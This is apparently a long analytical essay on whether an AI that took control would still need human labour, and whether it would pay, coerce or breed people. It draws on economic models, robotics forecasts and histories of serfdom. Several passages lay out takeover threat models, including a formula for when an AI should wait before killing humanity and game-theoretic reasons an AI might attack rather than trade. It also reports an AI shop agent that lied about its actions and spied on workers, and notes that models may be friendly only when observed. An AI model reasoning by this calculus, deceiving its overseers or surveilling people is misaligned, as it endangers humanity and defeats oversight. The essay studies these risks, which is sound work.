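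Even people who were happy to spend most of their money on one another's services would need a steady income from elsewhere, for example from shares or land. Patel points out that they would still want things machines make, while machines would not want a human barista. Suppose people spend 80% of their income on one another's services and 20% on machine-made goods. Every $100 that enters the human economy then pays for $80 of human services, the people who earn that $80 spend $64 of it on more human services, and so on. The $100 pays for a total of $400 of human services before it runs out.

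Korinek and Suh consider a stronger protection, in which society reserves some jobs for people even though machines could do them. They call these "nostalgic jobs", give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible. Trammell expects such rules to be temporary, because political systems run by AI would probably outcompete others if they were much more efficient.

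People could also become harder to employ in everything else. Patel expects factories and offices designed for AI workers that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Trammell agrees and adds that a person who did one-tenth of a job could lower the quality or speed of the whole product. In the test V − U − D > B, this would raise D and could make V negative.

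### Energy and land

A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Estimates of how much energy AI would need to do the same work vary enormously, depending on whether it has to imitate a brain. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws up to 700 watts. Matching the estimates of the brain's computing power that Restrepo cites would take between 10 and 1,000 of these chips, drawing 7 to 700 kilowatts. By that measure, a person is at least 70 times as energy-efficient as the chips.

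But AI doesn't have to copy the brain's operations to do a person's job. In August 2025 Google estimated that a typical text prompt to its Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours. If the answer saves someone ten minutes of writing, the writer's body would have used about 17 watt-hours in that time, or about 70 times as much. An AI could do a day's work with less energy than the worker's body uses in a day if it needed fewer than 10,000 such prompts. Long tasks can take much more computing than a typical prompt, so the advantage probably varies by job. The advantage is smaller for physical work, since a humanoid robot can use several hundred watts just to walk.

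These comparisons leave out the energy it takes to grow food. Feeding one person takes about half an acre of cropland. A solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre on average, so solar panels on that land could supply about 20 kilowatts, or 200 times what the person's body uses. That is enough to run about 15 H100s, with their servers and cooling. Those chips would exceed the lowest of Restrepo's estimates for the brain but reach only about a sixty-seventh of the highest. If the energy efficiency of chips doubled every two or three years, the same land could power enough of them to reach the highest estimate in 12 to 18 years.

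An AI that wanted human workers could feed them more efficiently by growing microbes with solar electricity. If a quarter of the energy ended up as food, each person would need 400 watts of electricity, which would take only 40 square metres of solar farm. Humanity uses about 2,500 watts per person for all purposes, though an AI trying to economise might provide much less.

In the 2026 version of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith calls this competition for energy and land the real economic danger of AI. The owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until others couldn't afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. He expects governments to step in, because societies rarely let markets starve most of their citizens. That expectation is reasonable where the government answers to its citizens.

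For now, a shortage of chips protects human workers more than any advantage they have in energy use. Once chips were plentiful, the land needed to support a person could be used to power machines instead, so the person's work would have to be worth at least as much as the machines' work.

### When the buyer is an AI

In all of these models, people own property and can turn down a bad wage. Restrepo's upper limit on wages doesn't depend on those conditions, since no buyer has a reason to pay more for a person than for the computing that could replace them. Barnett's argument about land doesn't depend on them either, since each worker would add less to output as more workers shared the same land, whoever owned it.

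Restrepo's lower limit on wages is less secure than the upper one. In his model, wages can't fall below their old level because people could always go back to producing things in the old way. But they could do that only if AI let them keep their fields and tools. An AI that wanted the fields for solar panels would have no reason to let them, which would leave only the upper limit.

Barnett's optimism about living standards also depends on ownership. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people could live very well on investments and government payments after their wages collapsed. All three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all labour. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce but citizens receive most of the benefits, including pensions of at least $5,700 a month. They suggest each person might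 have thousands of robots as "tireless servants". Qatari citizens can live like this because they control the state and its gas. In a world run by AI, people would be like migrants whose work nobody needed. Barnett himself says in his earlier article that we shouldn't rule out people losing their wealth to expropriation or violent revolution.

The rising rents in the land example would help a person who owned the half acre, because they could let it for $40,000 a year and buy food grown more efficiently elsewhere. If the AI owned it, the $40,000 in lost rent would be part of the cost of keeping that person alive.

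The demand for being served by a person comes from human customers, so it would count for little in the AI's calculation. People could still sing to each other and cut each other's hair, but this would give the AI no reason to supply them with food. Imas sees no reason to expect an autonomous AI to prefer dealing with people.

Patel also makes an argument that applies even if AI is aligned. People, companies or AIs that save and expand will come to own most of the economy, and those that expand fastest probably won't spend heavily on human services. Imas replies that most people get tired of accumulating wealth, and that rich industrialists have often ended up building libraries. Trammell and Patel think a few exceptions might be enough for the argument to hold, especially if they never died. An AI that valued growth for its own sake would be one of those exceptions.

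Even if the average person's work were worth less than their upkeep, a few people's work could still be worth far more. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers have different skills, a shrinking group of "superstars" can earn rising wages while automation devalues most other people's work.

The most pessimistic of these results apply only once machines can do nearly all work, including physical work. Human labour would be extremely valuable to an AI that could design a power station but not build or repair one.

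## How long AI would depend on human hands

If an AI took control of the world tomorrow, it would need people within days. A cooling pump in a data centre would seize up, or a storm would bring down a power line, and only people could repair it. Almost everyone in the debate accepts this, including writers who think a superintelligence would eventually have no use for anyone. They disagree about how soon machines could do the repairs, mining, building and chipmaking themselves. Some expect this within ten years, while others think fifty is more likely.

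### Self-sufficient AI

Butler thought machines would depend on people until they could reproduce by themselves. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made that idea more precise. She defined AI as self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would need the chips it runs on, the industries that make and power those chips, and robots to build and maintain everything.

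If everyone died tonight, an AI would first have to keep the existing data centres running. Robots would have to repair, and eventually replace, the power lines, the cooling systems and the buildings that hold the chips. The AI could run more copies of itself on the same hardware by training smaller models or making its code more efficient. Once those savings ran out, it would need more chips. Robots would have to extract very pure quartz from specialised mines, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits into them with lithography machines. They would also have to build data centres for the finished chips and power stations to run them.

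To keep growing for centuries, the AI would need new science. Whenever a mineral or power source ran short, it would have to find another. It might also have to cope with heat and pollution from its own factories and protect its equipment from solar storms. Cotra expects the hardware to become unrecognisable eventually. It might consist of microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

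An AI could be clever enough for all this and still not be self-sufficient. If people still maintained the power stations because nobody had built robots to do it, the AI might not outlast those people by much. Cotra thinks any such period of dependence would be short, because AI companies and chip factories would race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

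### Two forecasts

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years, and more likely than not will exist within ten. She debated this in 2026 with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

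Lee has seen promising robots spread slowly before. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where box-shaped, wheeled robots made by Starship delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee can't say exactly why. He drew a similar lesson from self-driving cars. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, but predicting how long it would take to reach 99.99% proved very hard.

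Cotra and Lee disagree about whether today's humanoid robots mainly lack good bodies or good brains. Lee emphasises the human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, recalled the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots can't learn from what a hand feels because engineers don't yet have sensors that can record it. Cotra thinks controlling the body is the bigger problem, as it was for self-driving cars.

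There is good evidence for Cotra's side. An expert who had devised a set of robot challenges told Scientific American that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter had seemed to require a sense of force. Robots at the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras, after learning from human demonstrations. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are just two rigid fingers on a cable. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. A better hand isn't essential for a job that a skilled operator can do with a crude one, although the job may take longer.

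Lee's argument about repairs is harder to answer. He imagines a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. A million of those robots would need 52 million repairs or replacements a year. If each robot lasted five years, the number would be 200,000. Better control can reduce wear, but it can't make a weak motor last for years. An AI might design a stronger motor, but testing its durability would take time.

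Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He says the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this know-how because chip factories can't keep up with demand, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work much of it out by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Collier objected that companies have less incentive to automate the many suppliers further up the chain, and Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would do that work. Lee's thought experiment also removes the experts overnight, but an AI with time to wait could learn from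 them first.

Even very good automation may leave people with a small part of each job. Lee expects companies to use specialised robots for 95 to 99% of a task and hire a person for the rest, such as setting a box of parts beside a robot that can't walk. People would still have to climb telephone poles and get into crawl spaces. If a mine in Chile needed a person for 1% of its work, that person would have to be in Chile.

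Binder doesn't think a few remaining human tasks would hold back growth much. If people had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. But this supports Lee on the question of survival, because an economy that was 95% automated could grow that much while people were alive and still stop if they died.

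AI might not need humanoid robots. Lee says cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines, perhaps with bigger knobs. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems could instead direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria are small and can reproduce quickly, but nobody knows how to make them build a chip factory. Lee thinks such technology might take decades to develop. Cotra thinks an AI far more intelligent than any person might develop it much faster, and she doesn't think that's very unlikely.

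### People with cameras and earpieces

Long before robots could do everything, an AI might supply the knowledge and leave only the physical work to people. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. A worker could repair a transformer without understanding it, because the AI would see the transformer through the camera and say which bolt to turn. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do the same work affordably, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

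Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Next, robots run factories without human labour, and finally, machines build things at the scale of atoms. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Reason |
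|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2-fold | AI coaches average workers up to the level of the best, or beyond |
| Better-run organisations | About 3-fold | AI plans and coordinates the work of whole firms |
| More manual workers | About 2-fold | People whose thinking AI no longer needs move to physical work |
| Total | About 10-fold | The three factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down |

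The first two figures are based on studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker, and the top firms produce about three times as much as the average firm. The threefold gain may be too optimistic, because some top firms probably owe part of their lead to better machinery, which advice can't supply. The last factor comes from having more people do manual work, not from greater efficiency. Without it, each worker would produce about six times as much as before, so an AI that needed only today's output could get it from a sixth of the workers.

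Human workers would easily pass the test V − U − D > B at this stage, because the AI couldn't keep its power on without them. But the cameras would also record how people did each task. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to use this data to give workers better advice, and AI could also use it to train robots. By doing physical work under an AI's direction, people might therefore reduce its later need for them.

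### How quickly robots could multiply

The world's most recent doubling in the number of robots took six years. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots and other automated machines might at first double in about a year once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

The first estimate starts from existing factories. American manufacturing has about $2.10 worth of buildings and machinery for every dollar of value it adds in a year. At that rate, the sector would take about two years to produce as much equipment as it already has. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make this two to four times faster, and after other adjustments they estimate a year or less.

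The second starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. It works day and night under expert direction, so it does as much as six people who each earn $40,000 a year. That work is worth $240,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in five months. Building new factories lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers shorten it to about one year. These estimates are loose, and one line in the note's appendix even gives the initial doubling time as "a few years".

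Binder reaches a similar figure from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Using American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, Binder calculates that an economy could double in size about once a year if machines did all the work and it reinvested its output. Allowing for construction delays, doubling would still take well under two years. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, growth would hardly slow, because robots and chips make up only a small part of total output.

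A robot economy could grow this fast because it could build its own workers. The present economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would make little sense, since nobody would be available to work in them.

But Binder assumes that AI can already do all the work. His tables record how much steel and electricity a factory buys, but not what a technician knows about an unreliable machine. His estimate is therefore much more useful for judging how quickly dependence on people might end once robots were good enough than for predicting when they will be.

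The robot industry would also start from a very small base. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. If each robot lasted only a week, like the one with the bad elbow, that year's output would keep about 300 working at any one time.

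Gears are the tightest limit on making more humanoid robots. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, which are gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, and the current supply is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Factories also take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. If demand for useful humanoids soared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and possibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that ordinary human engineers and workers run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots building robots.

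Binder also expects a slow start. He thinks that if AGI arrived today, total production would take several years to double, while robot production rose from almost nothing to tens of millions. More people might move into factory work during the boom. That would fit the wage models in which pay rises for years before it collapses.

Production would have to double 12 to 13 times to go from 16,000 humanoids a year to 100 million, which would take about 13 years at one doubling a year. Lee allows 10 to 20 years between a working prototype with human abilities and 100 million or a billion affordable robots, so he and the optimists differ less on manufacturing than in their overall forecasts. Most of his 50 years must come before the prototype, while engineers develop a body that is capable and durable enough. Cotra expects much less delay at that stage because she thinks existing bodies mainly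 need better control.

### Robots in late 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. ifeng's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot, picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the company didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long they took. If the success rate applies to each bracket and the robot moves 100 an hour, it would fail on about four an hour, and someone would have to deal with those, much as Lee predicts.

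General-purpose language models can also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on ten kinds of task using a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model practised every task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted it in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra always succeeded at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model put any laundry into the washing machine and left it there.

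Real workplaces can be harder still. Sina's *具身操控双双封0* (2026) reports that Astra and Fable both scored zero for handling objects in Robots' Last Exam, a new test based on jobs such as making coffee and milk tea. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports slightly better results from real robots on another test, where the top language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task took about half an hour and $115 of computing, far more than most people would charge for half an hour of manual work.

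Progress has been very fast, though. Playground, a company that evaluates robot systems, measures the odds that the best system will outscore an older one on the same test. Those odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous twelve months. On precision tasks, they rose 21-fold after a year without measurable progress. If this pace continued for another year, the best system would complete about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, for about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter.

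These results favour Cotra's view that robots mainly lacked good control, since better AI models have made existing robots more capable within months. They don't address Lee's point about repairs, because none of them measures how long a robot works before it breaks.

### AI agents that already hire people

Some AI agents already hire people to do physical work they can't do themselves. The start-up Andon Labs leased a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge of it. Luna chose the products, prices and opening hours. It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. Andon Labs told blooloop that Luna did so because it "knew that she needed them". According to Fortune (2026), Luna took on two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. An AI agent that runs a café for the same company hired a barista in a similar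 way.

Luna has been an unreliable employer. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop, spied on employees and, because of a system error, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

AI agents can also hire and pay people for single errands through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists jobs on offer there, including taking a photograph, attending a meeting, tasting food and surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), but it had far too little work for that many people. The reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing.

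These agents were spending people's money, so they are weak evidence for Stock's claim that people already serve AI. But half a million people signed up to work for AI agents before there was much work for them to do, which shows that an AI with money would have little trouble finding willing workers.

### How many people AI would need

Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. That is roughly 1% of humanity or less, so even now AI's need for workers gives it no direct reason to keep most people alive. It does give an indirect reason, because an AI could hardly get rid of everyone else without wrecking the economy its workers live and work in.

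Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people AI might need before it needs none. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation with millions of robots might need only thousands of humans to do what the robots can't. Lee thinks it would need far more, because the leftover jobs are scattered around the world. He first suggests tens of millions, then says he doesn't know whether the answer is millions or hundreds of millions. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, so if machines did 99% of all present work, the remaining 1% would occupy 35 million people. An AI with no human customers to supply could manage with fewer.

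Lee also doubts that AI would depend on just a thousand people for long. It could use a thousand humanoid robots instead, even if each one broke down every week and had to be repaired or replaced. That would take about 52,000 repairs or new robots a year, only about three times the number of humanoids made in 2025.

The more human workers an AI needed, the more people would have to cooperate with its takeover. An AI that needed 30 million workers in dozens of countries would also need functioning governments, companies and transport systems, and any of these could resist. If it needed only a few thousand workers, Cotra says, a small group of willing or coerced people might be enough. She wants researchers to map every stage of AI production, count the people each stage still needs and track how that number changes.

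### What dependence would buy

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. Cotra therefore treats self-sufficiency as a prerequisite for AI deliberately causing human extinction. Until then, even an AI that placed no value on human life would have a strong reason to wait.

Suppose it has a chance p of surviving without people if it kills them now. If it waits until it is self-sufficient, there is a chance r that people or a rival AI will shut it down first. Waiting also means giving up a share d of everything it could eventually have. It does better to wait if

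(1 − r) × (1 − d) > p

If p is 5%, r is 30% and d is negligible, waiting gives the AI a 70% chance of survival instead of 5%. Once better robots raise p to 90%, if r is still 30%, the AI does better to act at once. An AI with secure control over people and rivals would have an r close to zero, so it could wait until it was almost certain to survive alone.

Such an AI would lose very little by waiting 50 years, because only about one in 100 million galaxies would move out of its reach in that time. If Lee's forecast is correct, people could therefore have several more decades, but the forecast doesn't provide a reason for an indifferent AI to keep them after that.

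A less secure AI might have to bargain. While people still ran the power stations, they could ask for money, medicine or a say in decisions in return for their work. A promise to look after them later would be worth much less, because an indifferent AI would have no reason to keep it once robots could do the work. Binder sees a similar danger in politics. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. This has given citizens some influence, but rulers funded by oil can often ignore them.

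People could keep their bargaining power longer by reserving some essential jobs for humans. That would be difficult because each company would gain by automating its own work, even if together they removed humanity's best protection. Binder expects countries to face the same temptation, since one that allowed robots would soon be much richer than one that banned them.

In another essay, Ajeya Cotra describes a stage well beyond self-sufficiency, when humans would be "worse than useless" for achieving any physical goal, from mining ore to launching a spacecraft. V would then be negative, and people would fail the test even if their upkeep took no resources. But she thinks an AI could gain firm control of the world long before that, while it still relied on people for essential physical work.

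## Whether useful people would be paid, forced or bred

An AI that relied on people to mine copper would have a reason to keep its miners alive, but no reason to pay them or let them leave unless doing so got it more copper.

### The right to refuse

Under Ricardo's theorem, each side gains from trade compared with living on its own. According to *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, that comparison makes sense only if both sides own themselves and can choose to be left alone. Horses never chose to trade with their owners and couldn't opt out, so the theorem never applied to them.

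In the cloth and wine example, the dictator who conquered Portugal would give everyone the same jobs as under free trade. Suppose the Portuguese can survive on 0.4 units of each good.

| | Portugal can refuse | England has conquered Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes what | England cloth, Portugal wine | England cloth, Portugal wine |
| Total output | 2.2 cloth, 2.125 wine | 2.2 cloth, 2.125 wine |
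| Portugal gets | 1 cloth, 1.125 wine | 0.4 cloth, 0.4 wine |
| England gets | 1.2 cloth, 1 wine | 1.8 cloth, 1.725 wine |
| Portugal's alternative | Making 1 unit of each alone | Death |

Labour is equally efficient in both columns. Portugal's share falls by more than half because it has lost the option of supplying itself.

The essay's author accepts that Europeans could have grown richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but adds that they may have grown richer still by seizing the land, and that conquerors sometimes take both land and labour. Spain took both in the Andes, where from 1573 it made more than 200 communities send a seventh of their men to work in silver and mercury mines. These draftees were paid, though less than free miners, so a wage is weak evidence that a worker could have refused the job.

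### The hen and the egg farm

Hens are useful to farmers in the way some people hope humans will be useful to AI, because nobody has a cheaper way to make eggs. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how farms that care mainly about the number of eggs crowd their hens together to save money. Farmers also breed from the fastest layers, and they will have no use for hens once something else makes eggs more cheaply. The wish for cheap eggs is enough to explain all of this, without any ill will towards hens.

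The argument makes three claims about useful people, each of which needs its own support. The claim that they would live badly depends on whether comfort would raise their output enough to justify providing it. A caged hen lays about as well as a free one, but an exhausted electrician makes mistakes, so an AI might house its electricians decently and its ditch diggers badly. Some farms treat hens better because customers and campaigners object to cruelty, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this pressure works only if somebody with power cares about hens at least a little.

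The second claim is that an AI would alter people's descendants. Breeding has changed chickens. Their wild ancestors lay perhaps a dozen eggs a year and a modern hen lays about 300, and some chickens bred for meat grow breasts so large that they can't walk. Cattle farmers don't let their animals choose mates, because too much of the farm's future profit depends on the choice.

But breeding people would be slow. In a Soviet experiment that began in 1959, scientists bred foxes for tameness, and by the tenth generation 18% were as eager for human contact as dogs. Ten human generations take about 250 years. Cloning or gene editing could be quicker, but each child would still take nearly twenty years to grow up. An AI that wanted only labour would probably have good robots sooner. Breeding is more plausible if the AI wanted people for something that robots couldn't provide, such as the human symmetry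 in Yudkowsky and Soares's example.

The third claim, that usefulness gives the people now alive no security, needs the fewest assumptions. Egg farms usually kill hens before the age of two, when they start to lay fewer eggs, and hatcheries kill billions of male chicks a year because they will never lay. Hardly any individual chicken is safe, even though the species is in no danger. The AI would replace people in the same way if it found a more efficient worker of any kind, including a younger human.

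### Domestication as a benefit

In *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez accepts that an AI might in some sense farm people, but doesn't think this would have to be a catastrophe. Domestication has freed Bengal cats from constantly searching for food. They may have lost something too, perhaps by becoming bored, but Brennan-Marquez thinks it would be odd to call the change catastrophic for them. People under an AI's care might similarly flourish more than they ever could by themselves. Hundreds of millions of people don't get enough to eat, and reliable food and medicine would be an enormous improvement for them.

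The Bengal cat is a pet, though, and its owner wants it to be comfortable. Its comfort supports the hope that an AI would be fond of people, but has little to do with work. A guide dog is a better example of a working animal that lives well. Trainers use rewards because a frightened dog guides badly, and they look after its health because raising and training a new dog takes up to two years. An AI might treat skilled people well for the same reasons, at least while their skills were hard to replace.

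### When force pays

Landowners have often had to choose between paying people to work and forcing them to. The economist Evsey Domar set out a theory of this choice in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969; journal article 1970). Where good land is free, anyone can start a farm, so nobody will work for a landowner for less than they could earn alone, which leaves the landowner no profit. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can exist together, but never all three.

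His main example is Russia. Moscow spent 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595 at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden, and it rewarded its soldiers with estates. The estates were worth little without peasants, who were leaving for newly conquered land along the Volga. Russian peasants were still free to move in 1550, but a century later they were serfs. Even in the early nineteenth century, a landowner's social standing depended more on how many male peasants he owned than on how much land he had.

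Domar thought that in a society without technical progress, population growth would eventually end slavery, and the slaves would "become free provided they stay poor". As labour became plentiful, wages would fall to subsistence, and a free worker would cost hardly more than a slave while being less trouble. Owners would then have no reason to keep slaves.

If the theory carries over to AI, the risk of forced labour would be highest when people's work was most valuable, in the years before robots could replace them. Plentiful robots would end that risk, but they could also push wages so low that people couldn't earn enough to feed themselves.

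Even where labour is scarce, willing workers may produce so much more that force doesn't pay. Domar gives the condition for an owner to gain by freeing slaves:

P_f − P_s > W_f − W_s

P_f and P_s are what a free worker and a slave produce, W_f is the free worker's wage, and W_s is what it takes to keep the slave alive. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and earns 60, while a slave produces 70 and needs 20. The owner makes 50 from the slave and 40 from the free worker, so the owner does not free the slave. If the slave produced only 50, the owner would make 30 and would do better to pay wages.

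An AI could watch forced workers with cameras, which would narrow the gap in output between them and paid workers in any job that is easy to check. Cameras could show whether someone had dug a trench, but not whether a mathematician was withholding an idea. Even so, force can work on experts. The Soviet engineer Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber while he was a prisoner.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, are less hopeful about the advantages of willing labour. In their model, employers can spend money on "guns", meaning anything that forces workers to accept a job or its terms. This makes people work harder but always reduces total welfare, because workers lose more than employers gain, and an indifferent AI would ignore the workers' losses. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that coercion is more viable where workers don't have to invest in skills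 or equipment specific to one employer, which again suggests that an AI would be more likely to force ditch diggers than specialists.

The history doesn't fit Domar's theory perfectly. The Black Death made labour scarce in England after 1348, yet serfdom didn't return, and Domar admitted that he needed politics to explain why. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* describes another explanation, in which peasants gained because they could move to farms that the dead had left empty. Scarcity therefore makes workers more worth coercing but also gives them better alternatives. Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* compared 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757 and found that more land per worker led to more coercion on balance, although the effect weakened where land was especially plentiful.

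If an AI controlled the world, people would have only the alternatives it left them. Giving landowners all the land wouldn't have been enough to create serfs in Russia. The government also had to stop peasants from moving, because landowners would otherwise have competed for workers. A single AI that owned all the farmland would have no competitors, so it could offer everyone a bare living without having to stop them from quitting. People would do better if several AIs needed workers. Russia's richest landowners favoured free movement because they could attract peasants from smaller estates with privileges and protection.

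### Breeding AI to be gentle

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives a reason to doubt that AI would want to enslave anybody. Natural selection tends to produce selfish, aggressive creatures, and people may wrongly expect AI to resemble them. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition between companies and armies is already a form of natural selection among AIs. The essay argues that dog breeding is a better comparison. Breeders have made most dogs friendly by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. Developers likewise decide which AIs to build and release, and customers want AIs that are safe and helpful.

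The essay also quotes Darwin's remark that human breeders can select only for traits they can see. This remark is a problem for the essay's own argument, because developers might end up with AIs that are friendly only when observed. Researchers couldn't rule this out for the newer Anthropic models.

A gentle temperament in AI might not help people much. Egg farmers aren't aggressive towards hens, but hens still end up in cages. The author counts an animal as domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that definition AI is domesticated now. If an AI ever decided who could have children, people would be the domesticated species. The author hopes developers will make AI as submissive as the cow in a Douglas Adams novel that recommends the best cuts of its own body to diners. An AI with enough time could try to breed people just as eager to serve, whom it wouldn't need to pay or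 guard.

### Making trade worth more than conquest

Today's law puts AI systems in the position of the conquered Portuguese. Companies own them and can take whatever they earn or delete them for disobeying. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this makes conflict likely once AIs have their own goals and enough power to threaten people. They illustrate the danger with invented payoffs.

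| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. A treaty wouldn't help, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

But courts can enforce small bargains, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to be able to make contracts, own property and sue over damage, as corporations already can. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 bargains give each side 5,001, slightly more than it would get from a successful surprise attack. They cite evidence that trade has promoted peace between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less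 religious violence today, and Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace.

The bargain is weakest when one side no longer needs it. In the model, an attacker gets 5,000 in total no matter when it attacks. But a real AI that traded for years and then attacked would keep what it had already earned, so it would compare an attack only with the trade still to come. With fewer than 1,667 bargains left, it would do better to attack. At one bargain a day, it would reach that point about four and a half years before it expected human work to become worthless. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack first.

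Salib and Goldstein recognise part of this problem, since they say cooperation holds only if the number of bargains isn't fixed in advance. They leave out the possibility that future gains count for less, and say that including it would generally just mean more bargains. That isn't always enough. If each bargain has a chance q of being the last, the expected value of trade is

3 / q

This is more than 5,000 only if q is below 0.06%. At one bargain a day, a q of 0.06% means roughly a 20% chance each year that trade will end. If the risk is higher, trade is never worth as much as an attack.

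They also see limits to their proposal. Like Smith, they think trade won't protect people from an AI that is short of energy. And they think granting an AI rights would make no difference if it were so powerful that conquest would take almost no effort and trade would bring it almost nothing, because "We are dead either way." An AI able to decide humanity's fate would be that powerful or nearly so, so the proposal could help mainly before such an AI exists, by giving weaker AIs a reason not to seize power.

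Rights could also help a weaker AI grow rich and become that powerful. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on AIs improving themselves without human oversight, or getting better at tasks that people still do best. An AI with property would have something to lose if it broke these rules. They also suggest a system that could cripple advanced chip production if AIs attacked, which would hurt AIs much more than people. These measures might keep people useful for longer, but companies and countries would gain by breaking them.

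Even if everyone obeyed the law, contract rights would only protect people's freedom to refuse a bad deal. They wouldn't give people anything to live on if AIs outbid them for farmland.

### A kind master

An AI might pay its workers generously and never threaten them. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) uses Pettit's idea of freedom to argue that they would still be unfree, because the AI could interfere with them whenever it liked.

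Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would be a dictator even if it interfered only when that was good for people. A government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. An AI could ask people what they wanted and carry out their wishes, but they could do nothing if it stopped.

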